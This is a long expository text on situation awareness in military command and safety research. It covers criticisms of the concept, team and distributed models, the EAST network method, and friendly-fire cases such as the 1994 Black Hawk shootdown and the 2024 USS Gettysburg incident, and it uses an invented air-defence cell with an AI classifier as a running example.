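John Flach warned in a 1995 editorial that explaining an accident by a loss of situation awareness can be circular. An investigator might say that a crew flew into a hill because they had lost situation awareness, then cite the crash as the evidence that they had lost it. In a commentary in the conference volume *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), Charles Billings accepts Flach's point and advises against using situation awareness to explain an error at all.

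That advice goes too far, because the reasoning is circular only when the accident is the sole evidence of what the crew believed. On Eastern Airlines flight 401, the cockpit recorder picked up the first officer asking, seconds before the crash, whether they were still at 2,000 feet. His question is evidence of a wrong belief about height, and it would have been evidence even if the aircraft had pulled up in time. SAGAT answers also avoid the circularity, because researchers collect them before anyone knows how the trial will end.

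Sidney Dekker's objection about hindsight is harder to answer. After an accident, investigators know which facts mattered, so they can pick them out from everything else that was going on, notice that the crew lacked them, and call the gap a loss of awareness. The objection mostly affects the second premise, that the crew needed the knowledge and could have had it.

In 2007, a truck driver at Kerang in Australia drove onto a level crossing as a passenger train arrived, and 11 passengers died. The official investigation found no causal fault in the train, the truck, the road or the warning devices. It found that the driver had failed to respond in time but could not determine why. A jury acquitted him. He had used the crossing about once a week for seven years without ever meeting a train. To readers of the report, only the train matters, but some 350 earlier trips had given the driver reason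 to expect a clear line.

Billings's commentary addresses part of this problem by using Richard Pew's distinction between ideal awareness, which matches the real situation perfectly; attainable awareness, which is the best anyone could achieve with the available information; and the actual awareness that people have. Ideal awareness would require knowledge available only in hindsight, so it is not a fair standard for judging anyone. When people fall short of attainable awareness, training or a display that brings the information together better may help. If even attainable awareness was less than ideal, the operators never had the necessary information in a usable form.

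Suppose the invented cell shoots down the transport. A report that the commander "lost" awareness of the overdue flight would be wrong, because the liaison had not mentioned it and the commander never knew about it. Investigators could test how much awareness was attainable by giving other crews the same information in a simulator, stopping it at the same moment, and asking what they thought the aircraft was. If most of them also thought it was hostile, it would make little sense to blame this commander.

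The choice of words can have serious consequences. In 2013, a Canadian court convicted Karl Lilgert, a ferry officer. According to Dekker, the prosecution successfully argued that Lilgert had neglected a duty to maintain situation awareness. Nobody could reliably fulfil such a duty if investigators decide after the event what the person should have been aware of.

Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued more broadly in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that "loss of situation awareness", like "complacency", is a folk model, an everyday notion that sounds scientific. In their view, folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into parts, no test can prove them wrong, and people apply them far too widely.

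The complaint about labels fits many accident reports, but it fits much less well when researchers say which person lacked which fact, at which level and when. The complaint about testing is partly right. As Bakdash and colleagues say, Endsley's way of selecting correlations made it very difficult for the evidence to count against her. But when they included all the correlations, the average could have been zero, and it was not. The theory still does not state how large the correlation must be. It says that good awareness makes good performance more likely, which is compatible with almost any positive correlation.

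In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel that a large body of experiments supports situation awareness as a concept distinct from attention, memory, workload and performance. They said researchers can check the accuracy of a person's situation awareness against a "ground truth", meaning the real state of the world or how events actually unfold. They also argued that the concept helps diagnose problems, because an overloaded operator may need fewer tasks, while one with a poor picture of the situation may need a better display.

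This is a good answer to the claim that the concept has no scientific content. It also answers Flach wherever researchers have measured awareness separately from the outcome. It is a much weaker answer to Dekker's criticism of accident reports, because investigators normally have no measurements and decide after the accident which part of the ground truth was relevant. At level 3, a researcher who scores forecasts only by what happened next will sometimes rate a lucky guess above a sensible forecast.

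### Measuring awareness in a working headquarters

A working headquarters lacks almost everything SAGAT needs. Nobody can stop a battle and blank the screens, and often nobody knows the true situation against which to score the answers. The common operational picture cannot serve as the standard, because researchers want to examine its effect on people.

In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues argue that a method for measuring situation awareness in military command would have to assess people in several places at once, cover both individuals and teams, and work in real time. They found more than 30 existing techniques, examined 17 closely, and judged them inadequate for this purpose. They recommend combining several kinds of measure.

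The alternatives give only indirect evidence of what a person knows. Trained observers can rate a platoon leader without interrupting, but they have to guess from behaviour what the leader knows, which is even harder with a staff officer who sits reading a screen. Eye trackers record where that officer looks, which gives some evidence of level 1 awareness (perception) but very little of how the officer understood the information. Researchers can also analyse team communication or map how information moves through a network, but neither method directly shows what any one person believes.

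Military testers mostly use questionnaires to measure situation awareness. Green, Armstrong and Mantua, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, write that its measurement in operational testing is inconsistent and rarely objective. Operational tests are the final trials before a system enters service, so they are the last chance to discover that a new command system leaves its users less well informed.

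Their most practical suggestion is to add a simulated exercise lasting less than a day to a trial. Testers would know the true situation in the exercise and could pause it to ask questions. They can also disguise questions as routine communication. For example, someone playing the higher headquarters could radio the air-defence cell to ask what track 7 is and why the cell thinks so. Commanders get calls like that anyway, so the question need not make the exercise less realistic.

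Green, Armstrong and Mantua also propose measuring situation awareness with essential elements of information, the facts that a commander has told subordinates to find out. Units already report these, so testers would not need to interrupt anyone. If a trial contains 50 such facts and a sensor operator reports 40 of them, 36 correctly, the operator has reported 80% of the 50 facts and got 72% of the 50 right. Testers could also time the reports. The authors stress that nobody has validated this method.

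A score based on the speed and accuracy of reporting would be particularly hard to interpret in a headquarters that uses AI. If software finds the vehicles and drafts the reports, fast and accurate reporting shows that the software works. The score would be the same whether the officer who forwarded the reports understood all of them or barely read them.

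## Situation awareness in teams

Testing people one at a time can show that the identification officer has misjudged the unknown aircraft, but not that one question to the liaison would have prevented the mistake. Researchers describe that kind of failure mainly with two concepts, team situation awareness and shared situation awareness.

Endsley and Jones define team situation awareness as the degree to which every team member has the awareness that his or her own responsibilities require. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members who need to know the same things understand them in the same way. Members could meet this definition while all making the same mistake, so it is more useful to count awareness as shared only when their common understanding is also correct.

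### Who needs to know what

The table applies these definitions to the air-defence cell. Some entries come from the four members' answers in the SAGAT example, and the rest are assumptions. "Has" means a person needs the knowledge and has it, and a dash means the person's job does not require it.

| | Radar operator | Identification officer | Airspace liaison | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the aircraft is and where it is heading | Has | Has | – | Has |
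| It was sending a friendly code a few minutes ago | Has | Has | – | – |
| A friendly transport is overdue | – | **Lacks** | Has | – |
| What the aircraft most probably is | – | Wrong | – | Wrong |
| How well the radar is working | Has | – | – | – |
| Which missiles are ready | – | – | – | Has |

More than one person needs the facts in the first four rows, so the cell must have shared awareness of them. It has this for the first two. Someone who needs to know that the transport is overdue does not, and this probably led to the two wrong answers in the next row. The liaison correctly thinks the aircraft is a friendly one in trouble, but identifying aircraft is not the liaison's job.

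The members have 8 of the 11 pieces of knowledge that their jobs require, or 73%. Despite this seemingly tolerable score, the cell is about to shoot down its own side's transport, which is a good reason to read the table row by row.

A team can do well on shared awareness and badly on team awareness, or the reverse. If the liaison speaks up, and the officer and the commander then identify the aircraft correctly, the cell's shared awareness is complete. Its team awareness is still incomplete if the commander is wrong about which missiles are ready, a fact that only the commander needs. A team of specialists might have 40 requirements between them, with only one fact that two people need. If one of those two lacks it, the team meets 39 of its 40 requirements but has no shared awareness. Complete team awareness always includes complete shared awareness, however, because anything two people need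 to know is on both of their lists.

Endsley and Jones consider a shared false picture the most dangerous state a team can be in. Disagreement gives team members a reason to check, but a team that agrees on something false may carry on until an outside event reveals the error, such as a cockpit alarm about a mountain that the crew thought was somewhere else. In the SAGAT example, three of the four members believed the aircraft was attacking, so the liaison's different opinion was the only warning inside the cell.

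### How a team builds its picture

Endsley and Jones explain how teams get awareness under four headings: requirements, devices, mechanisms and processes.

A team member's requirements may include knowing how a colleague's task is going, how his or her own actions will affect it, and what that colleague will do next. The table leaves out one such requirement. The liaison needs to know that the identification officer is struggling with a silent aircraft, or he or she will have no reason to connect a late transport with it.

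Devices are the channels that carry information: speech and gesture, shared displays, and a shared environment. People notice a shared environment mostly when it is missing. A passenger can see the road and the driver's face, so they stop chatting when the traffic turns dangerous, but someone on the telephone can't see either and keeps talking. Pilots in separate aircraft listen for stress in one another's voices, and Endsley and Jones warned that replacing radio with a data link could remove that cue.

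The main mechanism is a shared mental model. Two people who understand a kind of situation in the same way will tend to draw the same conclusion from the same data without discussing it. Endsley and Jones think this probably explains why Mosier and Chidester found in 1991 that better aircrews communicated less often than poorer ones. Another possible explanation is that crews in difficulty have more to talk about. Duffy asked why anyone would employ several people who all thought alike. Endsley and Jones reasonably answer that mental models need to overlap only where one person's actions affect another's task. Stanton and colleagues go further and argue that team members need compatible pictures of the situation, not identical ones.

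Processes are the team's working habits. In a 1996 exercise by Taylor, Endsley and Henderson, teams had to search for hidden items, stage a mock bombing raid and reach a pick-up point on time. Members' instructions differed slightly, and some included information that would help the team avoid traps. The better teams stopped at each step to check that everyone understood the situation the same way. In the weaker teams, members went along with the group and kept contradictory information to themselves, and sometimes one confident person led everyone into a mistake. Endsley and Jones report no figures for these differences, and the observers seem to have identified the good habits after seeing which teams did well, so the exercise suggests explanations more than it tests them.

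Other research helps to explain the liaison's silence. Stasser and Titus found in 1987 that group members are reluctant to bring up information that only they have, and prefer to discuss what the group already knows. Rank matters too. In a 1953 study, bomber crews gave the pilot's views more weight than others' even when the pilot was wrong, and tended to neglect the gunner's and navigator's views even when these were right. The air-defence cell could therefore talk constantly without anyone mentioning the transport.

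*Situation Awareness and Team Performance*, by Salas, Prince and colleagues, centres on how team members share and revise their pictures of the situation. In Stanton and colleagues' summary, each member forms a picture from existing knowledge and information from the environment, tells the others about it, and revises it based on their responses. The revised picture then affects what the member notices next. Communication can make up for gaps in one person's mental model, because a colleague may know what an unfamiliar reading means.

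The account is better than the table at showing how awareness grows or decays over several minutes, but less precise about what counts as success. Salas and colleagues define team awareness as a "shared understanding of a situation among team members at one point in time", which does not separate what everyone must know from what only one person must know. The cycle can also spread errors. If the commander says "hostile" early and firmly, the radar operator may start to interpret the lost code as a trick.

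### Awareness as coordinated action

Nancy Cooke and Jamie Gorman doubt that a team's awareness is the sum of what its members know. In *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, Gorman, Cooke and Winner (2017) see it in the interaction between members. They point out that a military network may contain thousands of people with different jobs, and ask whether it is necessary, or even sufficient, for each person to be independently aware of a change.

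Coordinated awareness of situations by teams is a measure of how a team responds to an unexpected obstacle. Experimenters introduce the obstacle, for example by cutting a radio link without warning, and record who notices the problem first-hand, who tells whom, who acts together to deal with it, and whether the team overcomes it. They then compare this record with the response the obstacle required.

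The obstacle for the air-defence cell is the failed transponder. In a good record, the radar operator notices the lost code and tells the identification officer, the officer asks the liaison about missing flights, and the commander holds fire while the liaison calls the airfield. The commander does not need to know anything about transponder codes. The cell's actual record ends after the operator and the officer notice the loss, because neither of them asks the liaison anything.

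*Training Adaptive Teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) offers evidence on whether shared knowledge or practised interaction matters more. In the experiment, 26 teams each received one of three kinds of training in flying a simulated drone. Cross-training taught members about one another's jobs to build shared knowledge. Procedural training drilled a standard routine. Perturbation training disrupted the team's usual ways of coordinating, so members had to find new ones. Each team flew nine missions, three of which tested how well it adapted to new conditions.

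Teams with perturbation training did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. Cross-training increased members' shared knowledge of teamwork and gave the highest average performance in one test, while procedural training produced the least adaptable teams. Practice at coordinating under disruption therefore seems to add something that shared knowledge does not. The result needs repeating because there were only eight or nine teams for each kind of training. It also concerns adaptation, which is related to awareness but broader.

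A record of interaction can also miss false beliefs. If all four members of a cell wrongly believed that an aircraft was hostile but held fire out of habit, the record would show no problem. SAGAT would detect the false belief but would not show that nobody spoke. Endsley and Jones, who hold that awareness exists only in individual minds, would call what Cooke and Gorman record a team process. The disagreement is partly about terminology, and a trial of a new command system could sensibly use both measures.

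### Two cases of friendly fire

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook reconstructed the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). An AWACS radar aircraft was responsible for controlling both flights. One of its controllers had been in contact with the helicopters, while another dealt with the fighters, which were on a different radio frequency. The fighter pilots believed they were the first allied aircraft in the zone that day. The helicopters did not answer the fighters' electronic challenge correctly, partly because they were using a code meant for flights outside the zone. The lead pilot flew past and identified them as Iraqi. His wingman then radioed that he saw two helicopters, but did not say he was unsure what type they were.

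Team awareness was poor because the pilots lacked a fact that someone on the AWACS had. The two pilots also appeared to agree, although one had confirmed much less than the other thought. The definitions describe these failures well, but explaining them requires the accounts of communication, because the wingman's message strengthened a false belief even though it was true.

The second case occurred on the night of 21–22 December 2024 in the Red Sea, where the US cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for air defence in the carrier Harry S. Truman's group. Houthi forces had just attacked the group with drones and missiles. The cruiser's crew mistook two American Super Hornet jets returning to the carrier for incoming missiles and fired at them. The first jet's crew ejected before a missile hit their aircraft, and nobody died. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other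 jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

The Navy's investigation shows that people lacked particular facts they needed. The cruiser's system for electronically identifying friendly aircraft had been failing repeatedly, as several of its operators told investigators, but the people on duty did not know it was out of action. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had taken over at a shift change while the jets were returning. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, while the carrier was still bringing some in.

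The investigation concluded that the cruiser's commander "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Critics of accident reports complain about labels like this when they stand alone, but here the missing facts make the label specific. They also show why it matters which team is studied. People in the cruiser's operations room seem to have had a largely common and false picture, while pictures differed across the whole carrier group and one of them was right. A researcher would therefore find too much agreement by studying only the cruiser and too little by studying the group.

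A team can also fail to act in time on correct information. At 11:25 p.m. by the investigation's timeline, a lawyer on the carrier group's staff saw friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. Both missiles had left the ship by 11:26, so only an immediate order could have prevented the second shot. Under Cooke and Gorman's method, this would count as a problem that people noticed and reported but did not act on together.

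U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg, and poor cohesion across the group. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strikes. This fits the theory that people build shared mental models by training and working together, but does not prove it, because the equipment faults and the unexpectedly early enemy attack might have led a more practised group to fail too.

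### Does the same display produce shared awareness?

Military writers have often linked shared situation awareness to a common picture of the battlespace, but they describe the link differently. Nofi (2000), in *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness*, collected examples from American officers and officials. Two Army generals told the Senate in 1998 that shared awareness meant "a clear and accurate, common, relevant picture of the battlespace". Others said that shared awareness provides a common picture, and still others that it comes from having one. Nofi objected that the generals' definition mostly covers where everyone is, whereas a staff also needs to understand logistics, plans, command structure and the personalities involved.

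Researchers on the same project tested shared displays with a war game about hunting for Scud missile launchers. Six teams of four each played six games, one for each combination of three kinds of communication and two kinds of display tool. The teams played the games in different orders so that practice would not distort the comparison. The researchers measured shared awareness by how much the players' recommendations overlapped.

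Both the display and the means of communication had a statistically significant effect, so a common display and talking can each help. Voice and live text did not differ significantly. This seems to count against the worry that text loses the stress in people's voices, but a study of six teams could easily miss a real difference, and players in a game have less stress in their voices to lose. A larger limitation is that overlapping recommendations show only agreement, so four players who all wanted to search the same empty patch of desert would overlap perfectly.

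Taylor, Endsley and Henderson's exercise shows how a common picture can do harm. Some teams first watched a video that walked them through the mission. These teams did very well when events matched the video, but were far more likely than the others to fall into the traps. The video had given every member the same expectation, so nobody was well placed to question it.

People can also see the same information and decide differently. Adelman and colleagues found in 1996 that changing the order in which Patriot air-defence officers received information could change their engagement decisions by as much as fivefold. In a headquarters, an officer who has followed a track for ten minutes and one who has just sat down see the same symbol but have received different sequences of evidence. Reading the screen aloud at a change of shift would not remove that difference, so a good handover would also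 cover what the track had done earlier and which equipment had been failing.

Putting the classifier's "hostile, 0.87" on all four screens in the air-defence cell would probably make its members' assessments more alike. An observer might then mistake their agreement for four separate judgments, when it came from one piece of software. The liaison would still be the only one who knew that the transport was overdue, because a shared display cannot show information that nobody has entered.

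## Situation awareness as a property of a whole system

The commander in the air-defence cell depends on a radar, a classifier, three colleagues and the airfield staff who know which flights are late. Accounts of team awareness deal mainly with the people. Distributed situation awareness treats awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment, held in different parts and passed between them. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues have developed this account since the mid-2000s, and it remains the most disputed of the three kinds of model.

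### From the cockpit to the system

The idea comes from Edwin Hutchins, who studied how crews and their instruments do mental work together and called this distributed cognition. Salmon (2008), in *Distributed Situation Awareness*, quotes Hutchins's argument that many human activities have outcomes that researchers cannot infer from knowledge of the individuals alone, however detailed.

*State-of-Science*, a 2017 review of the field by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, compares theories using one of Hutchins's examples, an airliner's approach to landing. As the aircraft slows, the crew extend flaps and slats, which are movable surfaces on the wing, at set speeds to avoid straining the wing. In the example, the speed falls from 245 knots to 227, 177, 152 and finally 128. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew cannot memorize one set for every flight. Before the descent,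 they work out the weight, look up the speeds in a booklet, and set four "speed bugs", black pointers that slide around the airspeed dial. They then no longer have to remember the speeds.

If researchers stopped a simulated approach and blanked the screens, the pilots probably couldn't give the four speeds, but they could give the flap and slat settings, which are the same on every approach. Stanton and colleagues ask whether these pilots have poor situation awareness. On their account, the pilots know the sequence of settings, the pointers mark the speeds, and the cockpit has what it needs when the two are combined. A sensible designer of SAGAT questions might not ask for the speeds, but would then already have accepted that pilots can rely on the pointers instead of memory.

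Henrik Artman and Christer Garbis first applied this thinking to situation awareness in 1998. They described a model of the situation that is partly shared and partly distributed between "agents", which in this tradition can be equipment as well as people.

### The main propositions

Stanton, Stewart and colleagues gave the fullest early statement of this idea in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006), which defined distributed awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". In their example of a fire, a handheld analyser measures a toxic gas, compares the level with a threshold and signals a hazard. The firefighter carrying it reads the meter and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the gas endangers the crew, and orders everyone back to the vehicles.

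They drew six propositions from such cases, and the 2017 review expanded the list to eight. The main claims are these:

- Equipment can hold part of a system's awareness, as the analyser does.
- Each agent has its own view of the scene, which depends on its task. For people, it also depends on experience.
- Agents keep the system's awareness going through exchanges, which may be silent, like the pause in the doorway.
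- The agents' views have to be compatible. They do not have to be identical.
- One agent can make up for a gap in another's awareness, as when the analyser alerts a firefighter who had no idea that there was gas.
- Awareness is an emergent property of the system, meaning that nobody can find it by examining the parts separately.

The last claim is true in a modest sense. Whether news of the gas reaches the commander depends on how the people and equipment are connected, and a list of the information each one holds would not show those connections. It is less clear that this arrangement should be called "awareness", and Endsley objects to calling it that.

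### Why the views need to fit together

Endsley and Jones's shared awareness requires people to have the same understanding of whatever they both need to know. Stanton's group doubts that people reach the same understanding even when they receive the same information. Both pilots hear an instruction from air traffic control, for example, but the pilot flying relates it to handling the aircraft and the pilot monitoring relates it to other tasks. In the air-defence cell, the commander would take "friendly" to mean hold fire, and the radar operator would take it to mean keep following the track.

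They also think that trying to give everyone the same picture can do harm. In 2006 Stanton and colleagues argued that extra messages might bring irrelevant knowledge into play, delay action, and put too much weight on some connections. Salmon used the title "But I don't want to know what you know!" for a thesis chapter on a digital system for planning land operations.

The contrast with Endsley and Jones is smaller than this suggests, because they never asked for identical awareness of everything. Defining "compatible" awareness is harder. The 2017 review describes it as awareness that lets team members work together successfully. If success is the only evidence of compatibility, the idea is circular in the same way that Flach found "loss of situation awareness" to be.

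A stricter test, applied before anyone knows the outcome, would check whether all the views could be true at once and whether each agent has what its own task requires. The cell fails the first check because track 7 cannot be both an attacker and a friendly aircraft in trouble. If all four members agreed that it was an attacker, the cell would pass the first check but fail the second, since the identification officer's task requires the right identity. The second check extends Endsley and Jones's concept of team awareness to equipment.

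### Transactions

This kind of exchange is called a transaction. One agent passes on information and another combines it with information it already has, so the information changes as it passes between them. At the fire, a gas reading becomes a reason to leave, and then a sign of danger to the whole crew. Transactions can take place between two people, a person and a device, or two devices.

The 2017 review uses the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 to show how a chain of transactions can fail. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and they sent false data to the cockpit. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to take over without a clear indication of why. According to one plausible explanation in the review, noise, shaking and the flight display led the pilot at the controls to think the aircraft was going too fast, so he climbed to slow it down. The aircraft stalled and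 fell into the Atlantic.

Stanton and colleagues start with the exchange between the tubes and the cockpit systems, before any person was involved, whereas an investigator who studies individuals would concentrate on the pilot's false belief. That belief still matters in their account, because the crew needed an experience-based template for this kind of failure and the pilot seems not to have had one. They call such stored templates genotype schemata, and the ones a situation activates phenotype schemata. Genotype schemata correspond fairly closely to Endsley's mental models, and phenotype schemata to the situation models that fill them in.

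The approach is useful with AI because AI increasingly interprets information before a person sees it. In *Human Performance in the Spotlight* (winter 2021–22), Salmon says designers often neglect what information automation needs and what it needs to pass on. He mentions a collision in which an automated vehicle had detected an obstacle but did not inform its operator. Testing the operator's awareness would show that the operator did not know about the obstacle, but not that the vehicle had already detected it.

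### How analysts draw the networks

Stanton's group uses the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) method. Analysts break the job down into goals and sub-goals, watch people do it, and interview experts about their decisions. From this material they draw three networks. The task network connects goals that depend on one another, the social network connects people who communicate, and the information network (the 2006 paper calls it a knowledge network) connects the things the system needs information about.

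The information network takes the most work to build. Interviewers ask what the expert was looking for at each decision, which information mattered most, and whether any of it was uncertain. Analysts then reduce the answers to "knowledge objects". For example, when one expert said that the plan depended on the nature of the threat, the available intelligence and the climatic conditions, the analysts reduced this to "threat", "intelligence" and "weather". They join these objects into short propositions, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "aircraft – has – transponder". Finally, they mark which objects are active in each phase of the job and, optionally, who is using them.

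Here is a small network for the air-defence cell, assuming an observer has logged every exchange in the minutes since the unknown aircraft appeared.

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Classifier and radar operator | Position, speed and silence of track 7 |
| Radar operator | Identification officer | The track, and the loss of its friendly code |
| Classifier | All four screens | A symbol and "hostile, 0.87" |
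| Identification officer | Commander | "Probably hostile" |
| Airfield | Liaison | A transport is overdue |
| Liaison | Nobody | Nothing |

The lost code reaches only the identification officer, who passes on the assessment "probably hostile", so the commander doesn't receive the fact that might have cast doubt on it. The liaison knows that the transport is overdue but doesn't pass this on. The information network would contain "track 7 – sent – friendly code" and "transport – is – overdue", but no proposition linking the two, because nobody has yet considered that track 7 may be the transport.

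The system lacks a link from the liaison to the identification officer. With one sentence from the liaison, the officer would have both facts and could combine them, which is the officer's job. The commander would then need only the corrected identification. Telling the radar operator instead would give both facts to someone who does not identify aircraft. Showing the whole flight schedule on every screen might work, but it would give three busy people more to read.

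The network also shows that the classifier's label reaches the commander twice, once on the screen and once through the identification officer, who has seen the same label.

Finding the missing connection still requires judgment. Seven agents, counting the radar, the classifier and the airfield, could have 42 one-way connections between them. The log contains nine, and most of the other 33 would be useless. The analyst finds the important one by asking what identification requires, but Stanton's group criticises individual models for using that kind of standard. In 2006 Stanton and colleagues themselves described the information network as the "ideal" collection of knowledge for a mission, and thought it was probably best to construct it afterwards. Constructing it afterwards leaves room for the hindsight that Dekker complains of. Analysts could limit this by listing the necessary connections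 before an exercise starts.

### A frigate's operations room

The 2006 paper applied the method to a Royal Navy command team at HMS Dryad, a shore base with simulators of ships' operations rooms. The team ran a Type 23 frigate in three scenarios, against threats from aircraft, surface ships and submarines. An observer sat behind one crew member and plugged into that person's console to hear all the radio exchanges. In the air scenario, the crew member was the anti-air warfare officer, who plans the defence against air attack. In the other two, it was the principal warfare officer, who handles the ship's tactics, weapons and sensors. The researchers also recorded gestures, written notes and conversation off the radio, and interviewed an expert about the decisions.

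The complete information network contained 64 knowledge objects. Twelve had at least five links to others, and the researchers treated these as the core: intent, weapons, scenarios, threat, range, engage, radar, targets, status, intelligence, platform and hit potential. Ten of the 12 were active while the team engaged targets, but only five while it identified them. "Intent" was active in five of the seven phases, while "intelligence" was active only in planning.

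Crew members shared information mostly through the two warfare officers. People sat side by side but talked through headsets, sometimes pointing at a screen to clear something up. The common picture of the battle depended on the displays in front of the two warfare officers, so the researchers considered it extremely important that these officers sit together.

A SAGAT test of the anti-air warfare officer could have shown whether he knew a target's range, but not how much of the room's information passed through him or what information might stop moving if he were overloaded. Testing each crew member separately would have missed this too, because it depends on how they were connected. This is probably the most useful finding for someone adding an AI tool to the room, because a tool that sent its output only to those two officers would add to the traffic at the busiest point.

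Stanton and colleagues reported no scores for the accuracy of the team's knowledge, which is a major limitation of the study. "Range" in the network means that the task called for knowledge of range, whether or not anyone had the right figure. They also did not compare the networks with how well the team fought. They suspected that workload and uncertainty rise with the number of active knowledge objects, but left this for later research. The study therefore demonstrates a way of describing a command team more than it tests a theory.

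A second military study, *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System* (2008), used networks to follow an air battle and found that the nature of awareness and which agents held it changed from phase to phase. A single score for the whole mission would hide these changes.

### What the two sides disagree about

Researchers have located situation awareness in three places. According to *Is situation awareness all in the mind*, psychologists put it in people's minds, engineers put it in the objects that people use, and the systems approach puts it in the interaction between the two. Endsley, who compared distributed awareness with older models in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, holds the first view. Spelled out, her objection goes roughly like this:

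1. Situation awareness includes comprehending a situation and projecting what will happen, as well as having data about it.
2. Only something with a mind can comprehend and project.
3. Displays and sensors hold data, but they do not have minds.
4. Therefore, displays and sensors are not aware, and a system is aware only through the people in it.

Stanton's group replies with a different argument:

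1. Researchers want to explain why a whole system, such as a crew and its aircraft, succeeds or fails.
2. That often depends on information that no one person holds, and on how it moves.
3. Adding up separate studies of individuals does not capture those movements.
4. Therefore, the unit of analysis should be the system, and situation awareness belongs to it.

The first half of that conclusion follows well enough from the premises, but the second half does not. An analyst can study a cockpit as a unit without calling it aware, just as an economist can study a firm without thinking that it has a mind. The 2006 paper nearly concedes this when it says that equipment has some awareness "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually-relevant information", which is close to saying only that displays hold data.

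Endsley's second premise needs more defence than it used to. The gas analyser compares a reading with a threshold, and the 2006 paper stretches the term when it calls that comprehension. Software that recognises a type of aircraft and forecasts its path does something much closer to levels 2 and 3. Endsley can still reply that the software does not understand what it computes, but the disagreement is then about what understanding is, which a study of air-defence crews will not settle.

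The dispute over whether equipment is aware is largely about words, but the two approaches lead people to look for different things and make different changes. Suppose engineers feed the flight schedule directly into the classifier, and the label on track 7 changes to "friendly, 0.80". The commander holds fire, although only the liaison knows that a transport is overdue. Stanton's group would say that a new transaction between two pieces of equipment has improved the system's awareness. Endsley could agree that the commander now has the right identification, but would have reason to worry that nobody in the cell except the liaison could explain it or notice if the schedule were wrong. Both could be right, because the new link might improve decisions when the classifier is right and still leave people less able to catch its mistakes. A trial would therefore need to include cases in which the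 classifier is wrong.

Another possible test is whether measures of a team's connections predict its performance better than its members' individual scores do. If they add nothing, researchers could learn as much by questioning the members. Salmon's 2008 thesis proposed future work comparing designs for distributed awareness with designs for shared awareness. The 2017 review mentions growing laboratory evidence that applying principles of situation awareness improves performance. This evidence is a reason to take the concept seriously, but it does not favour either side.

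The practical difference between attributing situation awareness to a system and to a person is greatest after an accident. In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton argue that systems lose situation awareness and people don't. They use the Kerang level-crossing crash as their example. Besides the truck driver's role, they point out that reports of earlier near misses had not travelled through the rail system, a risk-assessment tool had raised too little concern, budgets limited upgrades, and physical features hid the approaching train. These findings are much more useful than saying the driver was unaware, because a safety authority can act on each of them.

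Salmon and colleagues take their case against individual explanations too far, however. They dismiss the boom gates, better lights, rumble strips and advance warning signs added after the crash as an attempt to fix the driver. But they also count the delay in installing boom barriers among the system's failures, which is inconsistent with dismissing the barriers once they were installed.

Salmon also argues that no individual can lose the necessary awareness alone, because no individual can hold it alone, but this does not follow. One runner can lose a relay team's shared lead by dropping the baton. Similarly, if the liaison in the air-defence cell had received three questions about missing flights and ignored them all, it would be odd to say that only the system had failed.

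The systems account also does not remove circularity as easily as its supporters claim. Salmon and colleagues explain a system's loss of awareness by saying that awareness is an emergent property of such systems. This classifies awareness but does not explain why the system lost it on one day and not the day before. The list of failures at Kerang is a much better explanation. Salmon and colleagues also say that studying exchanges avoids the need to see inside people's heads, but their information networks come partly from interviews in which experts report what they knew and noticed.

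Their article includes an imagined cross-examination of a doctor whose patient has died. The doctor says that the crucial fact was somewhere in the system but never reached him or her, and the lawyer then calls the next fourteen witnesses collectively as "the system". The joke points to a real difficulty, because a military inquiry that clears a commander on the grounds that a fact never reached the command post still has to ask who could have passed it on and what prevented them.

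### Matching the model to the problem

The 2017 review proposes choosing a model to suit the problem instead of looking for one best model. An individual model suits a stable task that depends on one person, and it usually takes fewer resources. A systems model is more likely to be useful when the task keeps changing and depends on many people and machines, with no single correct picture. The reviewers warn that people who use one model for everything may waste effort or miss the problem entirely.

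The authors include Eduardo Salas and Peter Hancock, who had developed team and individual models, but not Endsley. They also say that the more systemic a model is, the more problems it can cover. Systems models do cover a broader range of problems, but the authors' own comparison lists individuals' internal information processing as absent from them. An investigator who wants to know why the identification officer took silence as a sign of an enemy will need an individual model, even if the system includes many machines.

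The table adapts the review's comparison and adds the question that each kind of model would answer about the cell.

| | Individual models | Team models | System models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One person | Two or more people | People and equipment together |
| Main method | SAGAT questions | Questions about information and communication | EAST networks of tasks, people and information |
| Best use | Stable tasks with an agreed right way to do them | Work divided among people who must coordinate | Changing work spread across many people and machines |
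| Blind spot | Colleagues and equipment as holders of information | Equipment, and outside constraints on the team | What happens inside a person's head |
| Question about the air-defence cell | Why did the identification officer think the aircraft was hostile? | Who needed to know that a transport was overdue? | Where did the news of the overdue transport stop? |

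## What happens to awareness when a machine does part of the work

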